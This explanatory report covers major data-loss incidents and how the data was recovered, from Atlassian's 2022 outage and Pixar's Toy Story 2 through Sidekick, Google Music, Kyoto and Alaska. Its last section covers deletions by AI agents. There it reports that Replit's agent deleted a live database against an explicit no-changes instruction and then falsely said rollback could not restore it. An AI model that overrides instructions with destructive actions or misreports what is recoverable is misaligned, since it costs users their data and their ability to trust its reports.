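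The customers were hard to reach because the script had deleted their contact details along with their sites, leaving Atlassian without a full list of each site's administrators. Atlassian wrote to the billing and technical contacts it held elsewhere, but many were out of date. Staff spent days piecing together a new list from billing systems, old support tickets and backups.

Customers also had trouble contacting Atlassian. To use its support form, they had to log in and enter their site's address, and the form rejected addresses that no longer existed. Tickets that got through often failed to appear in the right queue, because the support system used the deleted details to sort them. As a workaround, Atlassian told customers to choose "Billing, Payments, & Pricing" from the form's menu.

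Stephen Deasy (2022), Atlassian's head of engineering, began taking questions on the company's forum a week after the deletion. An affected customer, Shane Doerksen, wrote that people were using the forum because they couldn't reach Atlassian any other way. He also objected to Viswanath's phrase "faulty script", because the script had done exactly what somebody told it to. The head of technology at another affected company complained that he had received no information and couldn't tell his own users anything.

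This failure had practical consequences. Each customer had to check its site before its users could return, so Atlassian needed to find the right person at each one. The missing contacts may have delayed the recovery itself, though Atlassian gives no figure for the delay. A customer that knows on the first day that an outage will last two weeks can also set up a temporary replacement, which is much harder to justify if the service might return in an hour.

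On the evening of 17 April, a little over twelve and a half days after the script started, Atlassian announced that it had restored the affected customers. It closed the incident late on 18 April, the date its review gives for the end of the restoration.

### Five minutes of lost work

For most customers, Atlassian restored the main databases to their state five minutes before the deletion. It used a single restore point because records in one database can link to records in another. If a Confluence page created at 07:33 links to a Jira task created at 07:32, restoring Confluence to 07:35 and Jira to 07:30 breaks the link. Atlassian could have tried a point closer to the deletion, but five minutes left a safe margin. Engineers restored the less central systems to the same point or replayed their recorded events.

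In the first few days, staff were less consistent and chose some backups by hand, without a common rule for which moment to restore to. As a result, 57 customers had some Confluence or Insight databases restored to a point more than five minutes before the deletion. Nobody noticed until an audit after the restoration.

Atlassian then recovered the missing data from its backups, but the customers had already gone back to work. Replacing their databases with newer copies would have erased what they had done since, so staff had to help each customer add the missing changes. They were still doing so when the review came out on 29 April, more than three weeks after the deletion. For these 57 customers, full recovery, including checking the data, took longer than the official two weeks. Atlassian's statement that nobody lost more than five minutes of data also depends on this later repair.

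### What Atlassian changed

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. In August 2022, it reported that it had also cut the number of internal services that could delete sites and products, designed soft deletes for both, and set up a way to recover customers' contact details if it lost them again. For the last quarter of the year, it planned its first exercise in restoring as many sites as it had lost in April.

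By November the design for sites had become a feature called Site Delayed Deletion, which wasn't yet in use. Atlassian said the feature would make a deleted site inaccessible for 14 days before erasing it, and an administrator could ask for the site back during that time. If it had been in place in April, the same wrong list would still have locked out hundreds of customers, but Atlassian could have restored their access without using backups.

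Staff had talked through several disaster scenarios, but they had postponed the practical restoration test, on artificial sites, until the next quarter. Customers could already use a new emergency contact form without logging in.

In March 2023, staff from 26 teams spent eight hours talking through the loss of Atlassian's entire platform. They covered six and a half days of imagined recovery, at the end of which parts of the platform still weren't working. One problem was that some systems needed each other to start. For example, the program that installed Atlassian's services fetched its components from a store, which was one of the services it installed. If both failed, staff couldn't restart either. Atlassian has since removed hundreds of these loops, in a project whose last major move finished in July 2025. This would help most if the whole platform failed, which didn't happen in 2022.

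It is harder to tell how quickly Atlassian could now restore hundreds of deleted sites. Reyes (2024) asked about testing in *Does Jira Have Disaster Recovery Testing Plan Docs*, and an Atlassian employee replied that the company tested its recovery plan every quarter in a simulation. Atlassian still aims to recover within six hours and lose no more than one hour of data, but there seems to be no public figure for how long a bulk restoration takes in these exercises.

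The 14-day waiting period now applies to products that customers delete themselves. Atlassian's *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site*, updated in July 2026, explains how to reactivate a product with its data during that time. Customers can't do this if they used the "immediate deletion process", so they can still hard-delete a product, whether on purpose or by mistake.

Some customers decided in 2022 that they shouldn't rely on Atlassian's backups alone. One told TechTarget that his organisation would start exporting its own copies (*Atlassian cloud outage postmortem seeks to build back trust*). Atlassian now sells a backup service, which Setlur announced as generally available in February 2026 (*Never lose a workday again*). It is meant to help customers recover from their own mistakes, including bulk deletions by broken scripts, and aims to restore a site within 12 hours with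 at most 24 hours of lost work.

The service costs extra, even for customers on the more expensive plans, and several of them complained about this under the announcement. The backups stay in Atlassian's own storage and can't be downloaded, so a customer who wants a copy that would survive a failure at Atlassian still has to export one or buy a backup from another company. The service also leaves out data that other companies' apps store outside Atlassian, so those apps need separate backups.

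## Checking that the restored data is complete: Toy Story 2

Pixar had to restore *Toy Story 2* twice. The first restoration took about two days and seemed to work, so the crew went back to making the film. About a week later they realised that files were missing or out of date, which put the whole film in doubt. Atlassian also found mistakes in an audit after its restoration, but those affected only 57 customers.

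Most of the detail comes from Oren Jacob, who watched the files disappear. In 2012, about fourteen years after the deletion, he wrote an account and gave an interview to The Next Web. Jacob calls his memory foggy and wasn't certain of the year, so his round numbers are best read as estimates.

### The deletion

About 150 people were animating, lighting and modelling *Toy Story 2*, while another 200 to 250 were finishing *A Bug's Life*. Nearly everyone on *Toy Story 2* had to read and change files on the film's main server, so they could also delete them. Pixar could have limited each person to certain files, but according to The Next Web, that would have taken too much of the administrators' time, especially near a deadline.

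Technical staff also routinely used the delete command to free up space in their personal folders, Maxwell reports in *A Coding Mishap Nearly Wiped Out A Beloved Pixar Masterpiece*. Somebody ran it at the top level of the film. According to the technology site TechSpot, Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull said in 2026 that the company never learned who it was, and that the person may not have known either.

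Jacob and two colleagues happened to be looking at the folder for Woody, the film's main character. It held about 40 files, and when they looked again it held four. They went up a level and saw folders for three other characters, then only one, then none. Jacob phoned the machine room and told the staff to unplug the server.

When Pixar restarted the machine a few hours later, the film's folder was about a tenth of its proper size. The phone call saved at most that tenth, but without it the whole folder might have been deleted.

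At first the staff weren't very worried. Somebody had once deleted most of the ants from *A Bug's Life*, and Pixar had restored them from backup without trouble. *Deleting Toy Story 2* (Walker, 2015) quotes a passage from Catmull's book in which he remembers everyone saying they would restore the film that night and lose half a day's work.

### The first restoration

Pixar's staff restored the film from tape backups within 48 hours of the deletion. To check the restored files, they rendered about 2,000 frames, one from each shot. Rendering a frame computes the finished picture from its characters, textures and lights, so the test used files from every part of the film.

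The pictures looked right. In the interview, Jacob says the apparent loss was a week of work on about ten shots. The staff could accept that, and they invited the crew back.

Over the next few days, strange errors kept appearing. Many involved an "attach", the moment when an object passes from one part of a character to another. When Woody takes off his hat, for example, it stops being part of his head and becomes part of his hand. Some people also opened their shots and found much older versions than they remembered, such as version 20 of a shot that had reached version 420.

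The staff compared more shots, concluded that the restored film was incomplete, and sent the crew home again. They discovered only then that the tape backups had been failing.

According to The Next Web, the backup had reached 4 gigabytes, the largest size the system allowed for a file, but the whole film took up about 10. New data was pushing older files out. The backup program should have reported this, but its error log was on the same full disk, so it couldn't record any errors. The log was zero bytes long, as it might have been if there had been no errors. Jacob also says a full disk hid the errors, though he is relying on memory.

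The limit did no harm for many months because the film's files were still small enough to fit within it. If Pixar had tested a restore early in production, the test would probably have succeeded, and staff might have kept trusting the backups after the files exceeded the limit. Backups of growing data need regular tests, which Pixar didn't run at the time.

### Why the test frames looked right

Jacob says he can't explain how the frames came out so well. The errors that the crew found later suggest some likely reasons, though.

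Rendering a frame uses only the files for that moment, so testing one frame can miss damage elsewhere in the shot. Film runs at 24 frames a second, so a three-second shot has 72 frames, and the staff tested one of them. If Woody takes off his hat in the last second, a frame from the first second can look perfect even though the files for removing the hat are damaged.

An old version of a shot also renders without errors. If an animator has spent a month improving the way Buzz walks and the restored file predates that work, the computer will draw the old walk, and only somebody who knows the shot will see that it's wrong.

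The staff had also written a program to check the restored files, but they wrote it in a hurry and it missed several kinds of error. They had no record of the intact film to compare the files with. Without a list of the files that should exist, a program can check the files it finds but can't tell which ones are missing. Jacob said in the interview that even if he had known that only 10% of the film wasn't on the tape, he wouldn't have known which 10%.

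The Toy Story 2 crew knew roughly how big the folder should be, since they could tell that only a tenth of it was left. Comparing the restored folder with that figure might have revealed that a lot of data was missing. It wouldn't have revealed that files were out of date, because the old versions were probably about as big as the new ones.

### The second restoration

About 30 of the studio's senior staff met to decide what to do. The best option seemed to be the last full backup that might still work, which was roughly two months old. About 45 minutes into the meeting, Galyn Susman, the film's supervising technical director, remembered that she might have a copy at home, where she had been working since her son was born.

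Susman and Jacob wrapped the computer in blankets and brought it to the studio in Susman's car. As soon as it was running, the staff duplicated everything on it in case the disk failed. They thought its copy of the film was about two weeks old.

Accounts differ on how Susman kept her copy up to date. The Next Web describes updates over a slow digital phone line, and Catmull remembers an automatic copy once a week. In Maxwell's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, Susman took the computer to the office every week. The difference matters because an automatic update after the deletion might have replaced her good files with bad ones. About nine days had passed since the deletion, so a two-week-old copy must have been last updated before it. None of the accounts explains why the next update didn't spoil the copy, which may have escaped the deletion only by luck.

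The staff compared Susman's copy with the old backup and found so many inconsistencies that they couldn't choose between them. They decided to build a new set of files, one file at a time, and collected a third source to help.

| Copy | Where it came from | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| A | The last full backup that staff thought might work | Two months |
| B | Susman's home computer | Two weeks |
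| C | Leftovers from failed renders, backup folders on animators' machines and stray files elsewhere on the network | Mixed |

First they sorted the files by comparing A with B:

1. If a file was the same in both copies, they accepted it.
2. If a file was only in B, they accepted it and assumed that somebody had created it in the past two months.
3. If a file was only in A, they set it aside to check by eye. People rarely deleted files from a film in production, so its absence from B was suspicious.
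4. If a file was different in A and B, they set it aside too.
5. They also set aside any file that somebody had changed since the version in B.

The first rule was fairly safe, because two copies made weeks apart are unlikely to have the same damage. The second was riskier, because there was no other version of the file to compare. But checking every new file by eye would have added to an already very large number of files to check.

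Jacob rounds the total down to 100,000 files to keep the arithmetic simple. Of those, the rules accepted about 70,000 and left 30,000 for people to check.

Ten or twelve people checked files from Friday to Monday morning, sleeping in shifts. Each had a printed list of about 500 files to check in eight hours, or roughly one a minute. They used a program called xdiff, which shows versions of a file side by side so that people can see the differences. Within a couple of hours, colleagues had written scripts that opened 20 comparisons at a time.

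For each file, they looked at the versions in A, B and C and decided which to keep. A newer version wasn't always better, because it might have been cut short. At 500 files a shift, checking 30,000 files would have taken 60 shifts, so each person would have had to work 40 to 48 hours that weekend. That is just about possible, and it fits Jacob's description of people who barely slept.

On Monday they had a new master copy of the film, though they had lost the version history of many files. The crew came back and rendered a test of every shot, and only a dozen or so failed. By then about twelve days had probably passed since the deletion: two for the first restoration, a week of work on the bad copy, and the long weekend.

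In the first round of test frames, the staff thought they had lost about ten shots, and in the second about a dozen failed, so no one could have known from the frames alone that the second restoration was better. The staff had more reason to trust it because people had looked at the doubtful files.

### The home copy in the popular story

In most retellings, Susman's computer alone saves the film. The story spread in 2012 through a short video made for the Blu-ray edition. *How Pixar Almost Deleted Toy Story 2* shared the video, then added Jacob's longer explanation. Techdirt's *How Toy Story 2 Almost Got Deleted* summarised the video as a trip to Susman's house and back, after which the staff found that most of the film was safe. Catmull's book also leaves out the first restoration and the merging of the copies. In 2026, TechSpot still called the home computer's copy probably "the only intact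 version of the film", although it mentioned that teams spent days checking files.

Jacob's account is more believable on this point because it explains why those teams compared 30,000 files. Nobody would have needed to if Susman's copy had been intact. Jacob thought it was the best of the three copies, but it was only partly complete and partly correct.

Pixar never recovered several per cent of the files, which would be several thousand going by Jacob's figures. He doesn't know why the film still worked without them. It may be because people rarely deleted anything, so the folder had probably filled up with files that no shot used any more. Losing those would have made no visible difference.

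Pixar also remade most of the recovered film before releasing it. At the end of 1998, the studio's leading directors and writers watched it and decided it wasn't good enough. Production stopped on 15 December, and in January the crew began again with a new story and about nine months to finish. They threw out nearly all the animation and camera work, but kept the main characters, Andy's room and a sequence set in a toy shop, so the recovery still saved Pixar some work.

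Catmull estimated that reassembling the lost film would have taken 30 people a year. An animated film has no raw footage to recut, unlike the Swedish reality series that producers had to recut after somebody deleted the finished episodes (Priestley, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, 2026). It is hard to say how good Pixar's second restoration was, because Pixar later rewrote the film. The crew used the restored files for only some months and never had to finish that version, so they may never have run into some of the gaps.

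### Judging a restored copy

Testing restored data shows that the parts the test uses are present and work together. This is especially useful after a merge, when a shot from one copy may not fit a character from another. But the test can't reveal a missing file that it doesn't use, or show whether a working file is the latest version.

To check that the restored data is complete, the staff need a list made before the accident and stored somewhere else. It should give the name, version and size of every file, along with a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do. A program can then compare the restored files with the list and report any that are missing or different. For a database, the list should record how many rows each table has and when somebody last added one. The list also has to be recent, or it will leave out the newest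 work.

If there is no such list, the people who made the data are the next best source. If all 150 members of Pixar's crew had checked the version number of the last shot they worked on, somebody would probably have found a shot at version 20 instead of 420 on the first morning.

If the whole crew worked on the bad copy for a week before anyone noticed the problem, they put in almost three person-years of work. Jacob told The Next Web that this work was "definitely wasted", but some of that week's changes could have survived, because the fifth sorting rule sent recently changed files to be checked by eye.

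Working on a bad restore also makes the next recovery harder, because the newest copy of a file may no longer be the best one. If an animator opens the old version 20, corrects the lighting and saves it as version 21, that file has today's date, while Susman's copy of the same shot might be two weeks old and at version 410. A program that always keeps the newest file would choose version 21 and discard version 410.

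Staff can limit this damage by saving an untouched copy of the restored data before anyone changes it. If the restore is bad, they can compare that copy with the current data to find exactly what people have changed since. They could also let a small group work on the data first. But Pixar's whole crew took several days to understand how bad the restore was, so a few people might have needed much longer unless they chose the most complicated shots.

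After Pixar restored the film, its priorities were to repair its backup system and make the delete command harder to access, according to Catmull. By 2012 the company was testing its backups continuously.

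## Recovering when the backup is damaged, partial or missing

Pixar's tapes were faulty and GitLab's nightly export was empty, but both found another fairly recent copy. Other organisations had no such copy of some or all of what they lost. Microsoft's engineers had to repair the Sidekick's broken database in 2009. Google collected lost songs from its customers' own computers in 2012, and Alaska's Department of Revenue rescanned 800,000 documents in 2006. Kyoto University permanently lost some research files in 2021.

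### Sidekick, October 2009

Unlike most phones, the Sidekick could lose all its personal data when the battery ran down, according to the Associated Press' *T-Mobile resumes sale of Sidekicks after data loss* (2009). Normally, the phone downloaded everything again from Danger's servers once it had power.

The servers failed at the start of October. ABC News' *Sidekick Disaster Shows Data's Not Safe in the 'Cloud'* (2009) dates the loss to 1 October, while eWeek's *Microsoft, T-Mobile Could Recover Sidekick Data, but Questions Remain* (2009) says the outage reportedly began on 2 October. *Sidekick Phones Lose All Personal, Contacts Data* describes how some users tried to fix their phones by taking out the battery. That erased the data on the phone, and the servers could not replace it.

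On 10 October T-Mobile announced that any data no longer on a customer's phone had "almost certainly" been lost, and that the chance of recovering it was "extremely low" (Zeman, 2009). In the same notice, it asked customers not to remove the battery, reset the phone or let it lose power. A phone that had stayed on since September might hold the only good copy of its owner's contacts, which would be lost if the battery ran out. Hiptop3's *What Caused the Sidekick Fail?* (2009) told Sidekick owners to copy their contacts somewhere else immediately and email their notes to themselves.

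The outlook then improved quickly:

| Date in 2009 | Event | Days since 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October | T-Mobile says the missing data is "almost certainly" lost | 9 |
| 12 October | The data service is working again, but without the old data | 11 |
| 13 October | T-Mobile says it may be possible to recover some of the data | 12 |
| 15 October | Microsoft says it has recovered most of the data, and perhaps all | 14 |
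| 20 October | Users can start restoring their contacts | 19 |
| 17 November | T-Mobile resumes sales of the phone | 47 |

In *Microsoft Confirms Data Recovery for Sidekick Users*, Ho (2009), a Microsoft vice president, wrote that the company's engineers had rebuilt the system "component by component, recovering data along the way". The work was slow because they had to keep the data intact, Ho said. Ho doesn't explain the repair further, but a damaged database often still contains most of its records. If the part that lists where each record is stored breaks, the program can't find the records still on the disks. Engineers can then repair one part at a time and copy out whatever becomes readable.

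Microsoft's recovery tool suggests that this is roughly what happened. Microsoft said the tool showed users the contacts they had on their phones as of 1 October. An old backup would have returned contacts from an earlier date, so the engineers probably recovered the contacts from the damaged system itself, or from a copy made just before it failed.

By 20 October many people had retyped some of their contacts. The tool let them keep both sets, merge them or keep only what was on the phone. Users knew their own address books, so letting them decide was much quicker than the merging that Atlassian's staff later had to do with each of 57 customers.

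Some users got only part of their data back. In eWeek's *Microsoft Posts Sidekick Restore Link on T-Mobile Website* (2009), one user reports recovering 64 of 300 contacts and another 34 of 62, including names without phone numbers. These are a few complaints from a forum, where satisfied users were less likely to post, so they don't show how common the problem was. But missing phone numbers are a plausible result of rebuilding a damaged database.

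Photographs, notes and to-do lists were due to be restored after the contacts. The Associated Press reported on 17 November that Microsoft had restored most of the missing data, but eWeek's *T-Mobile Begins Selling Sidekick Again After Server Outage* reported that users were still complaining that day about missing photos and even about receiving other people's. Sending a photo to the wrong person is arguably worse than losing it, because the owner also loses privacy. There seems to be no public date for the end of the restoration, so the Sidekick's full recovery time is unknown, but it was at least 19 days and, for some users, probably more than six weeks.

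### How many Sidekick users lost data

The figure of 800,000, often reported as the number of people who lost their data, was probably the number who used the phone. eWeek's article of 18 October uses it for the number of users, but another eWeek report from the same month uses it for the number of owners whose information had been deleted. The Los Angeles Times (2009) gave a reported total of 1 million users.

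Microsoft said that only a minority of users lost data, which would mean fewer than 400,000 people, or fewer than 500,000 on the higher estimate. Microsoft gave no number and had an interest in making the loss sound small. But its claim is plausible because phones that kept their power still held their users' data, even though the service failed for everyone. ABC News overstated the loss when it wrote that "literally every user" had lost the records stored on the system, unless it meant only the copies on the servers.

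### What caused the Sidekick loss

Microsoft blamed a system failure, as T-Mobile did, but didn't say how one failure could damage both the main database and its backup.

*About that data loss at Microsoft/Danger* quotes an article that gives a more detailed account from an unnamed insider. Nobody has confirmed it publicly. The insider says Danger's engineers were two days into a six-day backup, in preparation for a storage system upgrade, when a Microsoft manager told them to stop and start the upgrade. According to the insider, Hitachi, the storage supplier, had given assurances that a backup wasn't necessary, and Danger's engineers objected.

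The blogger understood the rumour to mean that the engineers had also deleted their only other backup during this procedure, which would explain why they had no good copy. But he couldn't imagine a storage engineer telling a customer to go ahead without a backup. He thought the engineer had more likely said only that earlier upgrades had gone well.

Both explanations could be true, since a storage failure during an upgrade is also a system failure. A fault in shared storage could have damaged the database and its backup without anyone interrupting anything. In either case, the backup wasn't independent enough to survive what happened to the original, and the engineers had to work with the damaged system.

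### Google Music, 2012: songs that had never reached a tape

Google had working backups when its deletion program removed songs that users wanted to keep, but the program had deleted many of the songs before Google could back them up.

The program worked in stages, using temporary copies of data to avoid slowing down the live service. Each stage relied on an earlier one having finished. Suppose one stage copies the list of songs that users still own, and another starts three hours later and deletes every song that isn't on the copied list. This works as long as the copying takes less than three hours. If the service grows and the copying takes four, the program deletes the songs that would have been added to the list in the last hour.

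Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. Google had allowed generous margins at first, but the early stages took longer as the service grew. Changes to speed up the program made errors more likely, and the 2012 redesign increased the risk further. Race conditions are hard to find because the program works correctly most of the time. Google's developers first suspected that a storage service had supplied bad data, and they lost time ruling that out.

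The other engineers matched the missing songs to backup tapes and found tapes for only 436,223 of them. About 161,000 others, or 27% of the total, had never been backed up to tape. The engineers started with the songs on tape and left the rest for later.

Even the songs on tape were hard to recover. The backup software couldn't handle such a large request, so the engineers split it into 5,475 jobs. They wrote a program to submit the jobs, because typing in one a minute would have taken more than three days. The jobs needed 5,337 tapes, but the company that stored them left 1,862 out of the delivery. Another 17 tapes were bad. Google had stored extra data on other tapes so that it could reconstruct files from a bad one, but it had to order those extra tapes by truck too.

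By the morning of 11 March, Google had copied over 99.95% of the data from the tapes. Users still couldn't play the songs because the Google Music team first had to reconnect the songs to people's accounts. An unrelated fault then hit the service and occupied the team for two days, so users got these songs back only on 13 March.

| Where Google found the songs | Number of songs | When users got them back |
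|---|---|---|
| Backup tapes | 436,223 | 13 March |
| Google's own music store | Most of the other 161,000 or so | Soon afterwards |
| Users' computers | A small part of the 161,000 | Over more than a week, starting on 14 March |

Most of the songs without a backup were ones that users had bought or received in promotions. Google's store still had the originals, so Google could supply them again. This was much faster than restoring from tape, because the store was already online and one original could replace many users' lost copies.

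Users had uploaded the remaining songs themselves, and some had made their own recordings. Google had the Google Music program on those users' computers upload the songs again. That works only if the user turns on the computer and still has the file, so anyone who had deleted the original to save space couldn't have restored it this way. Google describes the recovery as complete, but doesn't say how many songs users couldn't upload again.

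Measured from the start of the deletion, the full recovery took more than six weeks. The program first ran on 6 February, and the uploads continued until at least 21 March. Google usually gives the recovery time as just under seven days, counting from the first complaint to the return of the songs on tape.

### Kyoto University, December 2021: a backup program that deleted the originals

Kyoto University's supercomputer stored research files in an area called /LARGE0 and regularly copied them to another, /LARGE1. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the computer, also maintained the backup program. One line of the program deleted the program's log files that were more than ten days old.

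HPE updated the script and renamed a variable, a named slot for a piece of data, to make the code easier to read. HPE says in a letter translated by The Stack that it installed the new version over the old one while the old one was still running. The computer reads this kind of script a piece at a time, so it ran the beginning of the old version and then continued with the new one. The new lines used the new variable name, which the old lines had never given a value.

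In a simplified example, a script contains the command `find /LARGE0/$LOGS -mtime +10 -delete`, which deletes old files in the folder named by the variable `LOGS`. If `LOGS` has no value, the path becomes `/LARGE0/` and the command deletes old files from the whole storage area.

The deletion ran for about 43 hours, from 17:32 on 14 December to 12:43 on 16 December. It removed about 34 million files (77 terabytes) from 14 research groups, according to Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021). If the rate was even, the deletion removed almost 800,000 files an hour, and stopping it after four hours would have saved about nine-tenths of the files.

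The deletion removed only files that nobody had updated since 17:32 on 3 December, exactly eleven days before it began. HPE's limit was ten days, but the `find` command ignores fractions of a day, so "more than ten" means at least eleven. Researchers therefore kept their newest work and lost older files. That may be why the deletion went on for so long, since people are slower to notice the loss of files they haven't changed recently.

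The university could restore the files of ten groups from /LARGE1, but not those of the other four. Its backup behaved like a replica that updated only occasionally. Each run made /LARGE1 match /LARGE0, deleting any file that had disappeared from /LARGE0. Where the backup had run after the deletion, it had removed the second copy too, as the university explains in a statement translated in Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data* (2021).

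RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* reports that the university could not recover about 28 terabytes and 25 million files, which was 36% of the lost data by size but almost three-quarters of the files. It also reports that about 8 terabytes of actual research data is gone. The article doesn't explain the difference, but the other 20 terabytes may have been temporary files or other less important material.

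The university's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* shows that /LARGE0 held the originals and /LARGE1 held the copies. The Stack mistakenly describes /LARGE0 as backup storage, which makes the loss seem much less serious than it was.

HPE accepted full responsibility and replaced the faulty part of the program with a method that doesn't delete anything. The university resumed backups on 31 January 2022. When a file disappears from the original, the university now keeps the backup copy for about a week if there is enough space. That would have saved the four groups' files in December, because staff found the problem within two days. It wouldn't help with a deletion that nobody notices for two weeks. The university also advised researchers to keep their own copies of important files on another system.

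### Alaska, 2006: starting again from paper

Alaska pays most of its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2006, a technician accidentally erased the state Department of Revenue's scans of about 800,000 pages of dividend applications and supporting documents. No money was missing from the fund, which was worth $38 billion.

CBS News' *Alaska* reports that the technician reformatted a disk drive during routine maintenance and then the backup drive. The department then found that its tapes were unreadable. Shread's *Backup Failure Costs State a Bundle* (2007) reports a statement from the department's IT manager that describes a more complicated series of mistakes.

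Two sections of the department's storage system had become corrupted, and the technician had to erase them to repair them. He moved the database files first. The storage system identified its sections by number and the server identified them by letter, which made them hard to match, and he moved some of the files onto the sections he was about to erase. A Dell specialist connected to the same session also missed the mistake. One of the erased sections also contained the database's backup files.

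The department still had tapes, but they lacked the database's primary file because nobody had ticked the box to include it. This file works like a catalogue, and the database program can't open the other files without it. Staff found an older copy, which let them restore the records for 2000 to 2005 because those hadn't changed. It didn't match the newer records for 2006, so the department couldn't open its current backup of that data.

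The IT manager's version is more convincing than the report of unreadable tapes because it explains why the department recovered six years of records but not the seventh, and because the manager blames the department's own staff instead of the equipment.

The paper originals were still in more than 300 cardboard boxes. Staff created an empty section of the database for 2006 and scanned the documents again. Software linked each document to the right applicant when it could read the text, and people linked the rest by hand. The department said it permanently lost nothing.

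The accounts give the same number of documents but differ on the work involved. CBS News reports that about 70 people worked overtime and weekends for six weeks and finished by the end of August. The department's statement mentions four seasonal workers and two and a half months. Both could be partly right if the regular staff did most of the work in the summer and the seasonal workers stayed on to finish.

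The recovery cost $220,700, including $128,400 in overtime and $71,800 for computer consultants. That is about 28 cents a document, or 37 cents from each resident's dividend of $1,106.96. Most payments went out on time in October and November, so the public barely noticed the loss. The department had about three months between the accident and the first payments, but a bank or hospital that needed the same documents the next morning would have been in serious trouble.

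### Salvaging data without a good backup

Repairing a damaged system can recover data that exists nowhere else, including work from just before the failure. But engineers can't easily predict how long a repair will take or how much it will recover, because they discover the damage as they go. They can also make the damage worse, so it is safer to copy the damaged disks first and work on the copy.

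Repair is also more likely to work after a fault like the one Microsoft described than after a successful deletion. A fault can leave records intact but hard to reach, whereas a delete command lets the system reuse the space. At Kyoto, people were still using the storage area, so for up to two days new files could have overwritten the deleted ones.

Users' devices may hold copies that the company has no record of. These copies are often independent, because a script on the company's servers can't normally delete a file from somebody's laptop. But some devices copy deletions automatically, and others depend on the server, as the Sidekick did, so staff need to find out what a device will do when it reconnects. According to eWeek, T-Mobile gave its warning partly because a phone that restarted might try to synchronise with the damaged servers. If a device would accept the server's empty version,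 it is better to keep it offline until somebody has copied its data.

Recovery also depends on who has to do the work. Google's software could request the missing songs automatically, and each computer already had them in the right form. If a company has to ask thousands of people to search their old files, many won't reply.

Re-entering data from the originals is slow, but it is fairly easy to estimate how long it will take. A department that has 800,000 pages and can scan 20,000 a day needs 40 working days, or fewer with more staff or scanners. However, this recovers only what the originals contain. A paper application won't include a note that an official typed into the database a month later. Staff also have to repeat the checking and linking, which may take longer than the scanning.

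Researchers can do something similar by rerunning a calculation. If one of the Kyoto groups had lost the results of a simulation but still had its program and input data, it could have recreated them using more supercomputer time. A group that had lost experimental measurements might have had to repeat the experiment.

These methods work best together, starting with the quickest for each kind of data. Google didn't need users to upload songs that its store could replace, so it asked them for only a small part of the 161,000. Staff can do this only if they know what is missing. Google knew whom to ask only because it still had a list of each user's songs, even though the audio was gone.

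### Why early statements about permanent loss can be wrong

On 10 October 2009, T-Mobile said that the Sidekick data was "almost certainly" lost and that engineers were still looking for a way to recover it. Many reports were less careful. InternetNews' *T-Mobile, Microsoft* reported that T-Mobile was confirming a permanent loss. On 13 October the same site published Megna (2009), *T-Mobile May Get Sidekick Data Back After All*.

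An early assessment usually covers only the copies that staff know about and have had time to check. Some data may therefore survive even when the main database and the official backup have both failed. It may be on damaged disks that engineers have not finished examining, or in a copy that nobody has thought of on a customer's laptop or, as at Pixar, a colleague's home computer.

The first estimate of the damage can also be too high or too low. Kyoto University announced that it might have lost nearly 100 terabytes, then lowered the estimate to 77. Google's engineers counted the missing songs with a hastily written program, and they knew its shortcuts might have hidden further losses.

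Early reports of success are no more reliable. Microsoft announced on 15 October that it had recovered most or all of the data, but only its engineers had access to it. Users could not restore any contacts until five days later, and some then found most of theirs missing. Pixar's staff also invited the crew back after a restoration that turned out to be badly incomplete.

Wrongly announcing that data is permanently lost can do harm even if the data is later recovered. Google describes an email provider that told users their messages and contacts were gone, then recovered them several days later. By then, angry users had set up accounts elsewhere, and the old data was much less useful to them. Google doesn't name the provider, but the story closely resembles the Sidekick case.

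Waiting to warn customers until the engineers were certain would also have been a mistake in 2009, because every day more Sidekick owners would have let their batteries run down and erased the good copy on their phones. T-Mobile's warning was useful even though its forecast was wrong, and it would have saved more data if it had come in the first days of the outage. A company can tell customers to protect their own copies before it knows whether it will need them.

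Forecasts of recovery time are much better when staff have practised the recovery. In February 2011 Gmail lost a large amount of users' mail, and Google had to do its first large-scale restore from tape. It had simulated this many times, so it could estimate how long the work would take. It recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated time and restored all the accounts within several hours of it. Microsoft's engineers were probably attempting their repair for the first time and had much less to base a forecast on.

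## How deletions by AI agents were recovered, 2025 to 2026

AI agents delete data with the same commands as scripts and operators, so people recover it from the same kinds of copies. In four of the six deletions covered here, which happened between July 2025 and November 2026, the owners got their data back, within about two days where the recovery time is known. One developer recovered only part of a database, and the outcome of the remaining case is unknown. In three of the four successful recoveries, a hosting company had a copy that the customer had thought was gone.

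### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit's AI agent builds and runs web apps for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It could reach these records because the app used the same database for development and live data. Replit's chief executive promised to separate the two.

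The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier state, couldn't restore the data. When Lemkin tried it himself, it worked. He concluded that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion instead of relying on it (Fortune, 2025). He gave no exact recovery time, but the agent's wrong answer probably delayed recovery.

An agent can find out which copies exist only by checking, for instance by asking the hosting service for a list of snapshots. Without checking, any answer it gives about the copies is a guess, however confident it sounds. An agent that has just deleted the wrong data is also a poor choice to handle the recovery alone, because it still has the access it used for the deletion.

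### DataTalks.Club, early 2026

Alexey Grigorev's DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering. In early 2026 he wanted to move another of his websites, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, describes a cautious plan to move the existing pages first, then the domain settings, and to switch to a new version of the site only when everything worked.

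To avoid the cost and trouble of a second setup, he put the new site on the same infrastructure as the courses. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware.

Grigorev managed his systems with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had switched to a new laptop without copying this file, so Terraform had no record of his existing systems. When Claude Code ran Terraform, it created duplicates of systems that were already running.

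Grigorev asked the agent to delete the duplicates and gave it the old state file, which listed the real systems for both sites. According to BestHub, the agent suggested `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in that file, and Grigorev approved it. As at Atlassian, the command worked properly but the list was wrong, so it removed the courses' database, network, servers and load balancers.

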